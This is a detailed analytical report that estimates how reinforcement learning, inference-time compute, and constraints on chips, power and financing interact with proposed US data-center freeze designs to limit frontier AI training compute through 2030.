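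The chess models were trained with millions of times less compute than Grok 4, so the exact shares probably don't carry over. It is more believable that RL works better on a better-pretrained model and doesn't fully substitute for better pretraining, because Khatri and colleagues' result for Scout points the same way. A developer under a freeze would start from the strong models it already has, so more RL could keep improving them for some time, but returns would diminish sooner than if the developer could also enlarge the pretraining run.

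### The exchange rate between RL, inference and pretraining

Ord also equates a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute with roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference-time compute, based on Andy Jones's 2021 experiments on board games and work by Epoch AI. Combined with the o1 slopes, this implies that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take about a million times more RL compute. Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 multiplied RL compute by ten but raised the total by less than a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point.

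Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimates slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers, and that RL methods have probably improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' results, the best recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in RL compute as a common older one. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed for a given gain. The table shows what each method would need to match a tenfold larger pretraining run.

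| Extra compute goes to | Increase that matches ten times more pretraining | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10 to 100 times | Rule of thumb, Forethought |
| Inference | About 30 times | Ord |
| Inference | 14 times as many tokens, perhaps 4 to 5 times the compute | One benchmark, MIRI |
| RL | About 1,000 times | Ord, from o1 and o3 |
| RL | About 30 times | The same, if better recipes have doubled the slope |

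The first row comes from Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which relies on Jones's work and on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), so the first two rows are not independent. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a separate check on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 percent, and one trained with 10^25 needed 111,300. MIRI reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but its token counts give 14-fold. The smaller model probably also has about a third as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes less compute, which brings the ratio of inference compute down to 4 or 5.

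All these rates have limits. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that trading inference-time compute for training compute often works over only a few orders of magnitude. A model can fail at some tasks however long it thinks, and RL has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference-time compute would have let them do before. Parallel attempts help most when a computer can easily check them, as with a program that must pass a set of tests.

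Ord predicted in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase would end cheap RL scaling. Progress has continued since then. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was about 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch's *Data Insights* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the gain came from RL, so the rise doesn't show who is right about the slope of RL scaling.

The price of a given level of capability has also fallen quickly. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only threefold, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates the general trend at 5 to 10 times a year, but warns that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

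### Skipping a tenfold larger run

Suppose a developer has a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain and is considering a successor that would take 5 × 10^27. Training the successor would occupy all the chips OpenAI had in December 2025 for about 110 days at 30 percent utilization. The developer could instead keep the old model and let it reason long enough to match the quality of the successor's answers. The old model took 4.5 × 10^27 fewer FLOP to train than the successor would have, but the extra reasoning adds compute to every answer.

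If an ordinary answer takes the successor 10^14 operations, the old model needs 3 × 10^15 at Ord's exchange rate, or 2.9 × 10^15 more. This extra inference would use up the compute saved by skipping the larger training run after about 1.6 trillion answers. At a billion answers a day, that would take more than four years, by which time the model would be long out of date. For ordinary chat, the developer is better off skipping the larger run.

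Coding agents use far more compute. Epoch AI estimates from Meta's figures that each Meta employee uses about a million output tokens a day, with perhaps 25 input tokens for each output token. If the chips can reuse saved work for 80 percent of the input, this daily use takes about 6 × 10^17 operations on a model the size of Kimi K2.6, as much as 6,000 ordinary answers. The last column of the table assumes a million such users.

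| Compute per answer, old model against successor | Ordinary answers until the saving runs out | Days until it runs out, with a million heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 trillion | 830 |
| 30 times | 1.6 trillion | 260 |
| 100 times | 450 billion | 76 |

So the larger run is the cheaper choice for a developer with many heavy users, and at the middle rate it becomes cheaper within a year. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a general rule. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the cheapest plan puts a share of α/(α + β) of compute into training. If tenfold more training compute cuts inference compute 30-fold, α is about 1.5 and β is 1, so training gets 60 percent and inference 40 percent. A developer whose users already take more than 40 percent of its compute would normally train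 a bigger model. Under a freeze, it might not have the chips and would have to keep paying for longer answers.

Several things would postpone the break-even point. Most questions don't need 30 times as much reasoning, and a developer that reserved it for one request in ten would reach break-even ten times later. Better serving software would also delay it, as would not having to run the experiments that precede a large training run. But a chain of reasoning 30 times as long takes 30 times as long to generate on the same chips, and coding agents may gain less from longer reasoning because they already reason at length.

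A developer can also use extra inference compute once, during training, instead of every time a user asks a question. It runs its existing model on problems with a very large amount of compute, keeps the best answers, and trains the model on them. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this inference during training. Users then get some of the benefit without the long wait, and the developer doesn't need a larger pretraining run.

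### Heavy reasoning on a frozen stock of chips

Because of reinforcement learning (RL) and inference-time compute, a freeze that stopped the largest training run from growing would limit capability less than the run's size suggests. RL counts as training compute, but a developer can accumulate it over months and across many sites. Inference-time compute doesn't count, so a government that tracked only training compute would miss improvements that came from longer reasoning at inference time.

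But the chips used for a pretraining run become available again when it ends, while users who want long reasoning need chips every day. In the example, a million heavy coding users at the 30-fold rate would take up about 40 percent of the chips OpenAI had in December 2025. The same users would need just over 1 percent if the developer had trained the larger model. If OpenAI then did the larger run on the other 60 percent, it would take about six months instead of three and a half, and no chips would be left for experiments or other users.

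Demand for inference was already growing faster than supply before any freeze. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Both rates are rough, since nobody knows what mix of large and small models the tokens come from. Anthropic had begun cutting usage limits at busy hours and rewarding customers for working at quiet ones. *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic that companies serve.

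Under a freeze, capacity could still grow through better chips in existing data centers and better software. Epoch AI found in November that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The ratio, about 1.8, is a rough estimate of how much capacity could grow each year without more raw computing power, though part of that growth came from newer chips with faster memory. Design D would leave only the software gains. Even 1.8-fold growth a year would be far below tenfold growth in demand.

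Developers would have to ration compute. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the price of the largest models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones, which keep improving. Longer reasoning makes the shortage worse because each copy of the model needs more compute, so a developer can run fewer copies at once. A few wealthy customers could keep buying better answers every year. Developers' own staff would also be among the biggest users. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

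RL competes less directly with serving users for chips, because the model's attempts at tasks can run on serving chips when demand is low. In a test by Gao and colleagues based on a day of real requests, serving chips used about 19 percent of their computing capacity on average. The test ran one small model on eight GPUs, with enough chips to meet peak demand. A developer short of chips would fill the quiet hours with paying customers first, as Anthropic already does with discounts, which would leave fewer hours for training.

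## Forecasts and a worked estimate to 2030

Shortages of chips, power or money could limit training compute, as could a shortage of buildings. Chips, power and money were also hard to get in late 2026, without any national freeze.

### Chips waiting for power

In August 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks, and about $3 billion more every month after that. Some went into warehouses because the data centers meant for them lacked electricity, according to internal emails that Business Insider reviewed and Singh (2026) summarizes in *What are dark GPUs*.

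The amount of stranded hardware looks small so far. If a rack costs about $4 million, the August delivery was around 1,250 racks. They would need about 180 MW of IT power at 142 kilowatts each, the maximum given in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. The article also notes that the emails don't show that all the racks are idle, and Amazon says that storing finished hardware near its destination is good practice.

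Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI boom, thinks the problem is far larger. He estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry are in storage or without power, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). Nvidia's revenue last quarter was $115.8 billion (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026), so Zitron's figure is roughly two quarters of its sales. Chips normally take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, so much of that stock may still be going through normal installation.

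The shortage could soon shift from data-center space to chips. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect the world to add more than 50 GW of data-center capacity in 2027 and warn that memory and processors may become the tightest constraint in 2027–28. The memory maker Micron already has contracts for more than 75 percent of its fiscal 2027 deliveries, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

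Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* cites estimates that GPU deliveries will need about 12 GW of data-center capacity in 2026 and nearly 20 GW in 2027. Each figure is well under half of the 50 GW, but they leave out ordinary servers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

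If chips do run short in 2028, a freeze would cost less training compute than the lost gigawatts suggest.

### Grid power and on-site generation

The US grid can't supply the planned data centers on time. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the grid will gain about 15 GW a year, for all customers, of generation that operators can rely on at peak demand. It expects spare capacity to run out in 2027. Large gas turbines and their transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports turbine waits of four to seven years.

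Developers therefore generate their own power, often with smaller machines that are easier to get. OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus will power 1.4 GW of IT equipment this way, according to SemiAnalysis. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

Solar panels with batteries are another option. Newkirk and colleagues modeled the cost of each power source across the country, including the value of the computing a developer loses while waiting for power. Solar with batteries was cheapest in 85 percent of locations, or 55 percent if gas plants could open sooner. The result depends heavily on how much an hour of chip time is worth, and few large AI campuses have tried solar with batteries.

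Limited power supply slows construction and makes it more expensive, but a rich developer can usually generate its own power instead of relying on the grid if regulators keep issuing air permits.

### Money after the sell-off

On November 5, two days after the election, makers of chips and networking gear led a selloff in tech stocks. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects it to voters' rejection of data centers. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq then had its worst week since 2020, losing 10 percent in the week of Anthropic's stock-market debut.

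MacCarthy and Klaus blame overinvestment more than fear of regulation, because AI stocks were already falling in October. The two causes are hard to separate after November 3.

Borrowing has become the weak point of the buildout. Croucher reports a European Central Bank finding that most of the big US cloud companies now spend more cash than their operations bring in, and increasingly borrow to cover the gap. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* puts the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds at almost 18 percent and reports that the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default reached record highs. A company like CoreWeave can hardly borrow at that rate to build a new data hall.

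In August, before the crash, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. *Datacenters 2027* reports that tenants signed just under $1 trillion of non-cancellable leases in 2026 up to October, which should still be enough to get most of the halls due in 2027 and many of those due in 2028 built. Expensive credit is more likely to cut the halls planned for 2029 and 2030, which a freeze on approvals would also stop.

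### Forecasts without a freeze

Published forecasts of US capacity differ by a factor of almost three. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of new capacity in 2027, and *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis' figure for 2028 as 62.2 GW. SemiAnalysis' June forecast for 2030 was 84 GW. These figures are IT power, which SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks. Assuming 73 GW for 2029, halfway between the 2028 and 2030 figures, the four years total about 257 GW of IT power, or roughly 330 GW of facility power.

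Rystad Energy forecasts 121 GW of facility power for the same four years, just over a third of the SemiAnalysis forecast. To reach that higher figure, developers would have to build all 300 GW of announced projects on Rystad's list, plus others not yet announced.

Other forecasters are closer to Rystad. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecast just over 100 GW worldwide in five years. SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction, found about 35 GW of US projects that had cleared land since April 2025 and treated that as the most that could open from 2025 to 2027. By its count, 39 percent of the capacity promised for 2027 had not cleared land. SemiAnalysis counters that more than 24 GW is in advanced construction at just 40 campuses and due for delivery in 2027.

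Forecasts of training compute mostly extend a trend. Epoch AI estimates that it grows four- to sixfold a year. If it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2030 would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030, which implies much less compute. If that range refers to IT power, a 90-day run on 16 GW of very efficient 2030 chips would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a fifteenth of the trend estimate.

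### Assumptions for a freeze from 2027 to 2030

The estimate uses the five-factor formula for training compute. It has a low case, in which developers build at Rystad's pace, and a high case, in which they build at SemiAnalysis's. The freeze starts on January 1, 2027, and lasts through 2030. The other inputs are:

- **US AI power at the start: 30 GW of IT power.** The 22 GW of facility power at the end of 2025 is about 17 GW of IT power. Goldman Sachs and SemiAnalysis expect a total of 18 GW or slightly more to open in 2026, and the estimate gives 13 GW of IT power from that to AI.
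- **New halls:** 80 percent of new capacity goes to AI, and facility power is 1.3 times IT power.
- **The leading developer:** it uses 15 percent of US AI power. Forecasts of 5 to 6 GW of facility power for OpenAI at the end of 2026 are close to that share.
- **Chip efficiency:** 1.4 × 10^12 BF16 operations per joule of IT power at the end of 2026, which is Blackwell's level. It improves by 20 percent a year in the low case and 40 percent in the high case, except under design D, where it stays the same.
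- **The run:** 90 days at 30 percent utilization on half of the developer's chips, with its sites linked.
- **Left out:** chips moved abroad, and ordinary cloud halls turned over to AI.

The 40 percent figure has some independent support. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for IT power every ten months. The difference implies an efficiency gain of about 43 percent a year, though some of that may come from changes in which chips developers bought.

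Each design lets through a different part of the pipeline. Under design A, the low case removes the 16 percent of Rystad's forecast that still needs approval. The high case assumes that everything SemiAnalysis expects through 2028 already has permits or gets them quickly, and that nothing opens after 2028. That would require about 130 GW of approved facility power, a quarter more than Wood Mackenzie counted in early 2026.

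Under design B, the low case allows 36 GW of facility power to open, three-quarters of it in 2027. The high case allows all the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027 and a third of what it forecasts for 2028, most of which nobody has started building. The working figure of 55 GW under construction falls between the two. Under designs C and D, no new halls open.

| US AI capacity, GW of IT power (low–high) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
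|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 52–60 | 74–110 | 104–236 |
| A. No new approvals | 52–60 | 67–110 | 93–110 |
| B. No new starts | 47–60 | 52–77 | 52–77 |
| C. All building stops | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D. Building and upgrades both stop | 30 | 30 | 30 |

### The largest run

Multiplying these factors gives the largest run the leading developer could make, which is about 7 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, four doublings above Grok 4. The last two columns are based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, the low end of the three-to-sixfold range from the efficiency studies, with the end of 2026 as the baseline for effective compute.

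| | Training compute, end of 2027 (10^28 FLOP) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Algorithmic gain, 2026–2030 | Effective compute, end of 2030 (10^28 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1.5–2.1 | 2.6–5.3 | 5.3–22 | 81 times | 430–1,800 |
| A | 1.5–2.1 | 2.4–5.3 | 4.7–10 | 81 times | 380–840 |
| B | 1.4–2.1 | 1.8–3.7 | 2.6–7.2 | 81 times | 210–590 |
| C | 0.9–1.0 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.5–2.8 | 81 times | 120–230 |
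| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 81 times | 60 |

Designs A and B make almost no difference in 2027. By the end of 2030, the largest run is 4 to 12 months behind the no-freeze case under design A, a year and a half to two years behind under design B, and almost three years behind under design C. Under design D it is four years behind, because the run stays at its 2026 size.

In the no-freeze row, the largest run in 2030 would use 8 to 18 GW of IT power. As a rough check, this is close to Bengio and colleagues' range of 4 to 16 GW.

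That row also falls far short of the old trend of fivefold growth, which would require a run of 3 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030. The largest possible run that year is 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the high case. With these inputs, training compute falls below the trend by 2030 whether or not Congress acts.

A freeze would not affect training runs until they grew to the largest possible size, and nobody outside the companies knows how close they are. If the largest current runs take 5 × 10^27 FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, designs C and D would start to limit them in the spring of 2027. If Fithian's guess about GPT-6 Astra is right and they take only 10^27, the same designbs would start to limit them in the first half of 2028, more than a year into a total halt to building.

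The algorithms column probably overstates efficiency gains under designs C and D, because experiments need chips too. If gains slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives for flat compute, they would total fourfold over four years instead of 81-fold. That 20-fold difference is about as large as the gap in training compute between design D and no freeze in the high case. The amount of compute that research needs therefore matters as much to AI progress as the wording of the freeze.

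### Length and start date

If design B lasts only through 2027, the gap first appears in 2028, because halls already under construction keep opening. If every later hall then opens a year late, the largest run at the end of 2030 is 15 to 30 percent smaller than without a freeze, compared with 50 to 67 percent smaller if the freeze continues. A one-year freeze would therefore delay growth more than limit it.

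The start date matters most for designs C and D. A bill that Congress has yet to reintroduce is unlikely to take effect on January 1. If it took effect in July 2027, another 11 to 15 GW of AI IT power would already be online, and the largest run under either design would be roughly 40 to 50 percent larger throughout.

### Server swaps and number formats

Replacing chips accounts for the whole difference between designs C and D. By 2030 it makes the largest training run two to four times as big, so how a judge interprets "upgrading" in the federal bill could matter more than whether the freeze follows design A or B. If owners also converted a third of ordinary cloud halls to AI, design C would gain about 8 GW of IT power, an increase of roughly a quarter.

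Moving from BF16 to an 8-bit format would double every row, including design D's, without changing the ratios between them.

### The developer's share

If the leading developer used 30 percent of US AI power instead of 15 percent, and gave 90 percent of it to the training run instead of 50 percent, the run would be 3.6 times as big. Under design C, that would raise the 2030 range to 5–10 × 10^28 FLOP, about the same as the low end of the no-freeze case.

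The developer could do the same without a freeze. But data halls would be scarcer under a freeze, and if scarcity drove out weaker companies, the largest developers might gain a bigger share of what remained. CoreWeave's bond yield suggests that companies like it would be driven out first. A freeze could shrink the industry's total compute a good deal while shrinking the largest training run much less, and supporters who fear advanced AI most want to stop that run.

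SpaceX might lose more than this average under design B, because it builds so fast. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* reports that SpaceX aims for 13 GW in 2027 and that SemiAnalysis found 3.6 GW under construction. Some of its sites take only four or five months to build, so it has had no need to start the rest. A ban on new starts could block most of the remaining 9 GW unless SpaceX broke ground at every site before the deadline.

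### Chips sent abroad

The table assumes that no blocked capacity moves to other countries. If half of it did and US developers could use it, the largest run under design B in 2030 would be 66 to 75 percent of its no-freeze size, up from 33 to 50 percent. That would take 26 GW of extra IT power abroad in the low case and 80 GW in the high case. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the rest of the world will add only about 12 GW in 2027, so 26 GW over three years looks possible and 80 GW does not. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, are more optimistic about finding room elsewhere. They expect grid delays to hold up 10 to 15 percent of the world's data centers in 2030, and their model places more than 95 percent of that capacity at other sites, mainly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. However, the model considers only cost, energy, water,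 fiber and land, not local opposition or US export rules. The export ban in the federal bill would push the share that moves abroad back toward zero if the Commerce Department could enforce it. Capacity in China would mostly serve Chinese developers. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, expects Chinese capacity to grow from 40 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 60 GW by 2030, though he accepts that limited access to advanced chips holds China back.

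### Comparison with other forecasts

No published forecast appears to estimate how much a national moratorium would reduce training compute or slow AI progress. Rystad's and SemiAnalysis's scenarios cover state pauses and give results only in gigawatts. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 GW of the capacity due in 2028 would be in states with a pause if candidates who favored a pause won every race they were in, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidates won. They did not estimate how much of that capacity would be delayed.

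The closest claim is the LessWrong post's guess that a one-year freeze might delay the most advanced AI by "a matter of months". That looks reasonable, since under design B a one-year freeze leaves the largest run at the end of 2030 five or six months behind. The delay is short in the post because of better research on existing machines, and in the estimate because some halls were already under construction. "A matter of months" would be far too low for a freeze that lasted to 2030 and stopped work in progress.
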